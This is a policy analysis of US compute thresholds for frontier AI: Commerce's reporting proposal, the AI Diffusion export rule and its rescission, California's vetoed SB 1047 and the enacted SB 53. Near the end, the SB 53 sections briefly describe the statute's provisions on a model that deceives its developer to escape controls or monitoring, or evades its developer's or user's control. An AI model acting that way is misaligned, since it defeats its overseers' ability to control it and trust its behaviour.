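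BIS had not finalised the proposal when Trump revoked the order it was meant to carry out, so no developer ever owed the agency a quarterly report. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), a summary in a database of AI laws and policies, described the proposal as not finalised two months after its publication. The Defense Production Act still allows industry surveys, so a future administration could send another, but it would have to choose its own criteria for who receives it.

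### Export controls on model weights

The third rule was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency, although companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. It was an interim final rule, meaning that BIS put it into effect before taking comments. BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so it did not lapse when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January.

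Most of the rule dealt with exports of advanced chips, but it also added an entry, 4E091, to the government's list of controlled technology for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending these weights to any other country would require a licence, which BIS would presume it should refuse unless the destination was one of 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Under an exception, companies based in the United States or a partner country could store weights in most of the world if they met security conditions, but not in Macau or a group of countries of concern that includes China. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers produced abroad with chips subject to American export controls.

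Customers in other countries could still use the models through chatbots and other online services. BIS wanted to control the weights themselves because anyone who obtains them can copy them indefinitely and can more easily remove the model's safeguards.

BIS also explained why it chose 10^26 operations, which Executive Order 14110 had not done. Models trained with less compute were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts also expected the next generation, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The first reason is specific to export control, because the level at which a restriction could still keep a technology from an adversary may be well above the level at which a model becomes dangerous. The second is more relevant to safety, but it was a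 forecast, and BIS said it would consider better measures of capability as they became available.

#### Open-weight and fine-tuned models

The rule exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. Small companies could build products on them, and independent researchers could study their safety. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to a single foreign customer could therefore publish them without one. Few companies would give away valuable weights just to avoid a licence, but a developer that already favoured open release would have faced no restriction, however large its model.

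For other models, the count included fine-tuning but excluded collecting and curating training data. BIS kept private fine-tuned versions of published models exempt if the additional training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a changing reference figure, whichever was higher. That figure was the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks.

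The same figure could raise the main threshold. If matching the best open-weight model took more than 10^26 operations, that higher number became the threshold for closed models under 4E091. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. The table shows how the two provisions would have worked together.

| Compute needed to match the best open-weight model | Threshold for closed models | Fine-tuning allowance for published models |
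|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

In the last case, a company could have trained a published model further, using another 10^26 operations, and exported the result without a licence.

Under the two earlier proposals, Commerce would have updated the technical conditions itself. The AI Diffusion rule instead tied its threshold to the best open-weight model, so the number could rise without a new announcement. Exporters could classify their own models, with the help of published guidance or a technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to decide. But the compute "needed" to match an open-weight model depends on the developer. BIS noted that closed developers had private methods that got more capability from the same compute. An efficient developer might need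 10^26 operations to match a model that its publisher had trained with 2 × 10^26, and the rule did not specify which number counted.

The adjustment could only raise the threshold above 10^26. That suits export control, because there is no point in withholding what everyone already has. It would suit a safety law less well, because a model that could help someone attack a power grid does not become safer when a rival developer publishes an equally capable one.

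This rule also included part of the January 2024 cloud proposal as guidance. The guidance covered cloud providers that helped the American subsidiary of a company based outside the partner countries train a model above the threshold. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to obtain one.

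### The rescission of May 2025

In May 2025, as the compliance date approached, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice in the Federal Register and a replacement later. The control on weights had formally been in effect for four months, but BIS never enforced its licence requirement.

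An announcement does not amend the regulations, and it is unclear whether BIS had published the formal notice or a replacement by late 2026. Without that notice, 4E091 remains in the regulations and a later administration could tell officials to start enforcing it, whereas reviving a rescinded rule would require a new one. Under the May 2025 instruction, developers could export weights without a 4E091 licence and expect no penalty from BIS.

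### No federal rule for states to cite

State legislatures often define a term by referring to a federal regulation. If BIS had finalised its September 2024 proposal, a state could have applied its own safety duties to any model reportable under that regulation and relied on BIS to interpret the threshold. The AI Diffusion rule was a poor substitute even before BIS abandoned it, because it exempted open-weight models and governed exports rather than domestic safety. States that wanted to use 10^26 therefore had to write the number into their own laws and decide whether fine-tuning counts and who may change the threshold. They could copy BIS's definitions but could not count on a federal agency to update them.

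Without a lasting rule, the states were also free to act, although these rules probably would not have preempted state law anyway. BIS stated in both the September 2024 proposal and the AI Diffusion rule that the rule had no "federalism implications", the government's term for substantial effects on the states or their powers.

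## California's SB 1047, 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, about three months after Executive Order 14110. The bill used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations but attached much heavier duties to it. While the Commerce Department was working on its reporting rules, California legislators had to settle questions that the order had left to Commerce, including how to treat fine-tuned models and who may change the threshold. Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

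### The definition of a covered model

The bill's duties applied to "covered models", a term legislators redefined several times. The legislative tracking site LegiScan lists twelve versions of the bill on its *Bill Texts* page. The table shows the changes that most affected the bill's scope.

| Version | New models | Fine-tuned models | Who could change the compute figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar expected performance | Derivatives, whatever the compute | Legislature |
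| 16 April | More than 10^26 operations, or enough compute to match a 2024 model of that size | Derivatives, whatever the compute | Legislature |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Derivatives up to 25% of the original model's compute | Legislature |
| 20 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Covered models from 3 × 10^25 operations | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 |
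| Final text | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Covered models from 3 × 10^25 operations, if above $10 million | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 |

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) combined a compute threshold with a performance test. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and any model that a developer could reasonably expect to score similarly to such a model on common benchmarks. It also covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability.

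Read literally, the first condition applied only to models trained in 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), in an analysis with the same title as the bill, explained that the reference to the year was left over from earlier drafting. By 16 April the amended bill, now called the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used the year only in the performance test. That test covered any model trained with enough compute that it should perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

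The performance test was meant to keep the threshold useful as training methods improved. If a developer a few years later needed only 4 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 in 2024, the test would cover the new model, which a fixed threshold would miss. Commerce's later AI Diffusion rule also tied its threshold to performance, but it could only raise the threshold and so cover fewer models, whereas California's test could only widen the bill's scope.

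The test was hard to apply. No developer had yet officially reported a model of that size, so a new model could not be compared with one. A developer would have had to predict the scores of both its own unfinished model and a hypothetical one of that size. The Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used" and said the definition lacked clarity. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained of "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice.

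By 5 June the bill had replaced its performance test with a cost test, so a model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million to be covered. Supporters had been using the $100 million figure for months to describe such models. In April Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, told the Senate committee that models of this size would cost at least that much, and Wiener used the same figure to reassure start-ups.

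The new definition was much easier to apply before training, but it no longer adapted to better methods. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted that the threshold could turn out to be too high or too low. A model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a catastrophe, or models at 10^26 might prove harmless, and requiring rigorous tests of them would make little sense once models a thousand times larger existed. The committee therefore gave a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, power to reset the compute figures from 2027.

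The final text of SB 1047 gave the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, the power to update the compute thresholds with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. It required the agency to issue new thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models identified as likely to cause serious harm, advice from outside experts and companies, and any similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations. If it missed the deadline, the original thresholds would continue to apply.

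The final text did not define an operation or specify how to count operations. The Commerce Department proposed its counting rules on 11 September, two weeks after the Legislature passed the bill.

### Fine-tuned models

SB 1047 made developers responsible for what others did with their models, so it had to address fine-tuning, which the federal order had left open. If a customer further trained a company's covered model, the bill needed to establish which of them was responsible for the result.

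Early versions of the bill called every modified copy a "derivative" and put nearly all the duties on the original developer. The 5 June text set a threshold of 25% of the compute used for the original model. The Assembly committee replaced this with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much compute became the developer of a new covered model, with the full set of duties. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible for the copies it controlled and had to plan for what others might do with the other copies.

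The fixed figure is 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, slightly more than under the old rule, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27. For larger models, the change therefore moved responsibility to the fine-tuner after much less additional training.

The committee doubted its own fine-tuning threshold because it was not sure that any developer could guarantee safety against fine-tuning with up to a third of the original compute. A small amount of fine-tuning might make a safe model dangerous. Its analysis compared leaked specifications for GPT-4, which suggested training on 13 trillion tokens, with OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples noticeably changes how its models behave. The committee estimated those examples at about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of the training data. This doubt was one of its reasons for letting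 a state body change the threshold.

The final text added a condition that the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million. The drafters put the same condition in the definition of a derivative, so a copy fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a derivative under that clause only if the work had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative of this kind, although cheap fine-tuning was what had worried the committee. The original developer would still have had to take reasonable precautions against unsafe modifications.

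The bill also left a gap for models that started below the threshold, because its fine-tuning rule applied only to further training of a model that was already covered. If a developer took a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 3 × 10^25 of its own, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. The fine-tuning rule would not apply, however, and the bill did not specify whether the two amounts should be added together under the general rule.

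### What the $100 million test would have excluded

The bill defined training cost as the amount of computing used times the average market price of cloud computing when training started. Salaries, data and earlier experiments did not count, and a company that owned its chips had to use the market price instead of its actual expenses. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of this cost.

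Meta's Llama run gives a realistic speed for the calculation, about 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each H100 chip. At that speed:

10^26 operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69.4 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, the price Clark assumed in March 2024, the run costs about $139 million, which is above the $100 million threshold. The 69.4 million hours would cost exactly $100 million at about $1.44 an hour. At any lower price, a run of just over 10^26 operations would no longer have made a model "covered".

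The result also depends on how efficiently the developer trains the model. Clark's estimate assumed about 8 × 10^14 operations per second because he used the chip's speed for 8-bit numbers.

| Price per chip-hour | Operations per second per chip | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest run covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 4 × 10^14 | $208 million | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | 4 × 10^14 | $139 million | 10^26 |
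| $1.00 | 4 × 10^14 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $2.00 | 8 × 10^14 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |

Two developers could therefore have used the same number of operations to train models in the same month, and only the less efficient developer's model would have been covered. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million is also below the cost threshold. Clark's estimate of $104 million exceeds it only because it allows for bugs and failed runs, and the bill did not say whether those counted.

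The cost test kept falling computing prices from bringing ever more developers under the bill, because a company still had to use more than $100 million worth of computing on one model to be covered. The Assembly committee stressed this when it told start-ups that the bill's requirements were "not onerous".

The $100 million test had the disadvantage of also limiting the state agency. Neither the agency nor the Board could change the amount, which would have risen with inflation from 2026. At $2 per GPU-hour and Meta's training speed, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so a compute threshold below that would have had no effect. California could not have matched the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, because a run of that size costs about $14 million at the same rates.

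That limit would soon have tightened as computing became cheaper. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, as Epoch AI has found, the cost of 10^26 operations falls from $139 million to $100 million in about a year. By January 2027, when the agency was due to issue its first figures, they would cost about $60 million, and $100 million would buy roughly 1.7 × 10^26 operations. The agency could have raised the threshold above that level, but lowering it would have had no effect. The Assembly committee noted that the Legislature might have to lower the cost figure if cheaper models proved dangerous.

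The $10 million condition for fine-tuning made much less difference. On the same assumptions, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $42 million, and the price of a chip-hour would have to fall below 48 cents before the condition excluded anyone. The condition would have mattered mainly if the agency had cut the compute threshold for fine-tuning to less than a quarter of its original level.

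### How closely the bill followed the federal order

Supporters presented SB 1047 as consistent with federal policy. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill used the same threshold as the order's reporting requirements and called its main provisions "generally aligned" with them.

That was accurate for the number, and both texts used the phrase "integer or floating-point operations". Wiener also gave a reason for the number, which the order had not done. He said that the largest existing models had used only about 10^25 operations and showed warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so it was prudent to start testing above 10^26. In June the Assembly committee described the threshold as roughly ten times the compute of any existing model, but a month later Meta released Llama 3.1, which had used more than a third of the threshold amount.

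The bill's definition of a computing cluster also nearly copied the order's. It kept the figures for computing speed and networking but left out the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. Commerce also dropped that condition from its September 2024 proposal.

SB 1047 did not include the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. That threshold would have been hard to reconcile with the bill's cost test, because a training run of that size costs well under a million dollars.

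The dangers that concerned the two governments were similar too. SB 1047 defined a "critical harm" as one of the following, if a covered model or derivative caused or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
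- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

SB 1047 covered models based on their compute and cost, and its list of harms set out what their developers had to prevent. The executive order had instead used its list of dangers to define which models it covered, with a compute threshold as a temporary substitute.

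The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but wanted to remove the $500 million figure, because a developer could hardly tell from preliminary tests how much damage a cyberattack would do. The final text kept the figure and also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

### What developers would have had to do

The federal order required companies to report on their models, whereas SB 1047 would have regulated how companies trained and released them. The bill's duties would have begun before training.

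A developer first had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. A "full shutdown" meant stopping training and every copy the developer controlled. Earlier wording had alarmed developers of open-weight models, who feared they would have to disable copies on other people's computers. The Assembly committee narrowed the definition to exclude those copies.

The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its safeguards, how it would test for critical harms, how it would account for later modifications, and when it would order a shutdown. Senior staff had to make sure the developer followed the protocol. The developer had to publish a version with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and show the full text to the state's Attorney General on request.

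Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to test whether it could cause a critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The bill prohibited such release or use if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The order had no such prohibition, so a company could still release a model after reporting alarming test results.

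After releasing a model, the developer would have had to send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would also have barred retaliation against employees who reported violations or serious dangers.

The bill required companies that operated large clusters to check any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model. The companies had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the computing. The requirement applied to all such customers, while Commerce's January 2024 proposal for cloud providers covered only foreign ones.

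Unlike the order, SB 1047 set penalties, which the Attorney General could seek in court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty was up to 10% of the market cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a run costing $139 million, the maximums are about $14 million and $42 million. Courts could also award damages and order a company to change its conduct. Cluster operators faced smaller fines, starting at $50,000.

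Unlike the order, SB 1047 did not require companies to report planned training runs or who held the weights, although a developer that sent its protocol to the Attorney General before training would have revealed that a run was planned.

### The missing exemption for harmless models

Early versions of the bill were closer to using compute as an initial filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend. A developer above the threshold would have been exempt from most of the duties if it made a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities with a margin for safety. It could make this determination before training, for example because the new model would be weaker than one already known to be safe, or after testing the finished model.

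The Chamber of Commerce coalition called this step a "catch-22" because a developer needed test results to begin training a model but could not test the model until it was trained. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer had to consider whether it could make the determination, and if it could not, it could still train the model with the safeguards in place. By 16 April the step was optional and had been renamed the "limited duty exemption".

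The Assembly committee then removed the certification provision. It thought that asking companies to certify a model that did not yet exist was confusing, and that the bill assumed models above the threshold were inherently risky. The removal made the bill simpler but stricter. A developer whose tests showed that its model was harmless would still have needed a protocol, yearly audits and statements of compliance. It could not have rebutted the presumption of risk, whereas the EU's AI Act lets developers do so. SB 1047 softened this only by holding developers to a standard of reasonable care for most duties, so a low-risk model would have needed fewer safeguards.

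Later amendments favoured the industry. A June version required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor before release. The final text dropped the certificate but required yearly audits from 2026. Plural Policy, a website that tracks state bills, summarises an intermediate version in which developers still had to certify their compliance to a Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. By the end of August, the bill no longer included the Division or the perjury provision, and it required "reasonable care" to avoid producing a dangerous model instead of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

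### Who should regulate: Sacramento or Washington

Wiener argued for a state law because Congress had not acted. He told the Senate committee that it was doubtful Congress and the White House would act together, and that California, where much of the industry is based, had to act. Supporters added that companies had already promised to do most of what the bill required. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had voluntarily committed to the White House to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights. The Senate committee also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had told the United States Senate that it was "vital" for companies to follow safety requirements that included external testing.

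This shows that testing and security were feasible and that the companies had accepted them in principle, but not that the companies had agreed to the rest of the bill. The commitments, as the committee quoted them, included no legal bar on release and no fines, and because they were voluntary, a company could abandon them without being sued.

The business coalition agreed that SB 1047 shared some of the order's aims, but objected that the bill was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date" in federal guidance, voluntary commitments or other countries' laws. It wanted California to wait until the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the federal AI Safety Institute had finished their work on testing. Otherwise, it warned, developers would face inconsistent state rules. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, dismissed the dangers as "speculative fiction". The Senate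 committee rejected that charge, citing industry leaders' own warnings. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill.

The Legislature accepted part of the argument for federal standards. Early versions of the bill required developers to implement all relevant federal guidance and industry best practice, which opponents considered unworkable. The final version required developers only to consider that guidance, and required the state's guidance to be consistent with it. The bill also did not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it or that its requirements strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

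Some opponents of the bill wanted Congress to act instead. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to Wiener opposing the bill and arguing that the federal government should set rules for frontier AI, particularly where national security was at stake. Wiener replied that he would also prefer a federal law, but Congress had not passed one and probably would not. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, partly because federal standards for testing AI were still at an early stage.

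In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if the Legislature amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, instead of prescribing and enforcing safety practices before any harm occurred, and it objected to the Frontier Model Division. The final text met several of these requests. For example, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its safety protocol and how faithfully it had followed it. In August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. His assessment weakened the claim that no frontier developer could work under the bill, although he did not endorse it.

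People also disagreed about how burdensome the bill would be. The Assembly committee called the requirements basic risk assessment, while the law firm Orrick (2024) described them as "substantial compliance obligations". Both descriptions are reasonable, because testing and security were already common practice at the largest companies, but audits, published protocols and liability for releasing a dangerous model would have been new.

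### The veto

The bill passed the Senate 32 to 1 in May. The final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the entry on the act in Kris Yotam's wiki. The Assembly vote fell short of the 54 needed to override a veto.

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) likewise identified the choice of covered models as his main concern.

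The business coalition had made much the same complaint in April, when it called the definition both too broad and too narrow. The cost calculation supports the claim that it was too narrow. Newsom wanted rules that could adapt to a fast-moving technology, and the bill let an agency change the compute thresholds. But no regulation under SB 1047 could have extended its duties to a newly trained model that cost less than $100 million, however dangerous the model proved.

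His argument is less convincing as a reason to have no law for large models. A bill that also covered small models would have reached the start-ups and universities that the cost test was meant to spare, and they could less easily afford yearly audits. His point about settings also fits some risks better than others. Where a company deploys a model matters a great deal for decisions about loans or medical treatment, but it matters less for a model that can explain how to make a weapon, because the danger comes from what the model can do for anyone with access to it.

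Newsom wrote that California had a role in regulating even the national security implications of AI, and that a state law might well be justified without action by Congress if it was based on evidence. His objection to a threshold based on size alone therefore left room for another state bill, and Wiener introduced a narrower one, SB 53, in 2025.

Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of large corporations. He rejected the suggestion that the bill was not based on evidence, and pointed out that Newsom's veto message criticised it both for doing too little and for doing too much. He complained that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. The federal order was still in force then, but it required only reports.

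## California's SB 53, 2025

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned a group of experts to advise the state on regulating the most advanced AI models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, before the group had finished its work, and later amended it to follow much of the group's advice. The Senate approved the final bill by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. The National Law Review describes California as the first state to impose broad safety and transparency requirements on developers of advanced AI.

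The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, although President Trump had, eight months earlier, revoked the federal order that introduced it. The duties above the threshold are much lighter than SB 1047's. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and follow what they publish, but the Act does not let the state stop them from releasing a model.

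### The Working Group's advice on thresholds

Newsom's group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. It distinguishes four things that a threshold can measure:

- the developer, for example its head count or revenue;
- the cost of building the model, a category in which the group put training compute;
- the model's performance in tests, for example at finding software vulnerabilities;
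- the model's impact, for example its number of commercial users.

The group wanted lawmakers to choose a threshold that fits the law's purpose. They can exempt small companies if they want to spare start-ups, or test for a dangerous ability if they want to prevent its misuse. But test results are available only once the model exists, and user numbers only after release, which is too late to apply rules about how the developer chooses its training data. Outsiders also need a way to check whether a company meets the threshold. Citing an earlier New York AI policy, the group warned that a law may fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

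Training compute does well on timing and measurement, but the group concluded that lawmakers should not use it alone. It cited the familiar problems of better training methods, distillation and inference compute, and added that text, image and video models need very different amounts of training compute, and that training compute does not measure how widely people use a model. If lawmakers used compute at all, the group thought it might work best as an "initial filter" for finding developers who deserve a closer look, which is also Heim and Koessler's position.

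Among the cost measures, the group thought compute might still be the best, because dataset size and money are hard to compare between developers. SB 1047's $100 million test had this problem. The group also wanted lawmakers to have a way to change both the threshold's value and what it measures.

### Why the number stayed

SB 1047 stated the 10^26 threshold in its own text instead of referring to the Biden order, so Wiener could use the number again in SB 53 after the order was revoked. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by former CSIS fellow Laura Caroli, still traces the high thresholds in these bills to the Biden order.

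The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, mainly explains the number by comparison with other laws. It matched SB 1047's threshold and was ten times the European Union's. Wiener added that companies training at this scale were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their most advanced models. The Legislature wrote in the Act's findings that it wanted to track the frontier of AI research without burdening smaller companies behind it. These are reasons for a high threshold, but they don't show that 10^26 is better than, say, 5 × 10^25. (The committee also described the figure as operations per second, the same mistake that journalists had made about the federal order. The Act itself counts total operations.)

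Newsom objected in 2024 that a law covering only the largest models would miss smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous. SB 53 still has this gap. It keeps the vetoed bill's compute threshold and covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised biology model falls outside it at any size. The Legislature conceded in the findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. SB 53 differs from the vetoed bill mostly in placing lighter duties on developers, which reduces the harm a crude threshold can do.

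### What counts as a frontier model

The Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 later copied this definition.

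The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that “frontier model” and the terms in the federal order and the EU's AI Act are not synonyms, although lawmakers use them all for the most advanced systems. Unlike the federal definition, California's does not require a model to have dangerous abilities, so a harmless model above the threshold is still a frontier model.

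The Act also specifies that later training counts, which the federal order had left open. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then applies three rounds of reinforcement learning that use 10^25 each, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The model now counts as a frontier model, even though no single stage reached the threshold.

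The rule is less clear when a second company does the later training. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 appears to make the result a frontier model. But the Act defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the second company used less than a third of the threshold. On the most natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody owes duties for the model. That reading also exempts a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model for a few thousand dollars, which is probably what the drafters wanted. But the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the counting rule, so a court could add the original run to the second company's total.

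Another gap concerns distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs. The Act does not mention computing used to generate training data, so only the computing used to train the new model itself seems to count toward the threshold. The Act also does not define an operation, and the Commerce Department never finalised its counting rules, so California's developers have to rely on the technical convention.

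### From $100 million to $500 million

The bill's text of 8 July had no revenue test. It applied to any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. At the July hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the Working Group's warning about compute and announced that Wiener had agreed to a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million. The committee wanted to spare smaller start-ups. Anthropic had suggested the same figure nine days before the hearing in its proposal for a transparency law.

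Amendments on 5 September raised the figure fivefold. A second committee analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated 11 September, lists the increase among many changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

| | Text of 8 July | July committee amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Developers below the revenue test | Not applicable | No duties | Lighter duties |
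| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Who could change the definitions | Attorney General, from 2027 | Attorney General, from 2027 | Legislature, on yearly advice |
| Maximum civil penalty | Not specified | $10 million | $1 million |

The final text created two tiers of developer. Any company that has trained or begun training a frontier model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding those duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

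Like SB 1047's cost test, the revenue test keeps the heavier duties from applying to more companies just because computing gets cheaper. A company that can newly afford a training run above the threshold becomes a frontier developer, but the heavier duties apply only once it also has large revenue.

Revenue is a poor measure of what an AI company can build. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and $50 million in sales could easily pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, yet it would have only the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. A test based on spending would impose the heavier duties much sooner. The federal FRONTIER Act of 2026 uses spending tiers.

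### Duties in each tier

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Report on each new or substantially modified model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
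| Internal use of models | No regular report | Summary of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
| False or misleading statements | Prohibited about catastrophic risk | Also prohibited about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging contracts; notice of rights | Also an anonymous internal channel |
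| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The most important of these duties is the safety framework, in which a large frontier developer must describe how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds, how it protects the model's weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The Act therefore uses compute and revenue to determine which companies are covered, but each company sets its own capability thresholds. This resembles the initial filter the Working Group recommended, except that a good test result does not relieve a developer of any duties.

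The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate than precise ones. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the bill prescribes no particular standards. The main safeguard is publication, which lets customers, researchers and legislators compare companies' frameworks. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

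The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The July text set the casualty threshold at more than 100.

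The duty to report incidents is narrow. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, whereas under the July text any unauthorised access to the weights would have counted. Loss of control also counts only if it kills or injures someone. However, even if no one is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to escape its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

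The federal order had required companies to report planned training, but SB 53 does not require developers to tell California that they have begun a large run. The public reports are due when the developer releases the model to others. The quarterly summaries on internal use partly fill this gap, but only large developers submit them.

#### Penalties and enforcement

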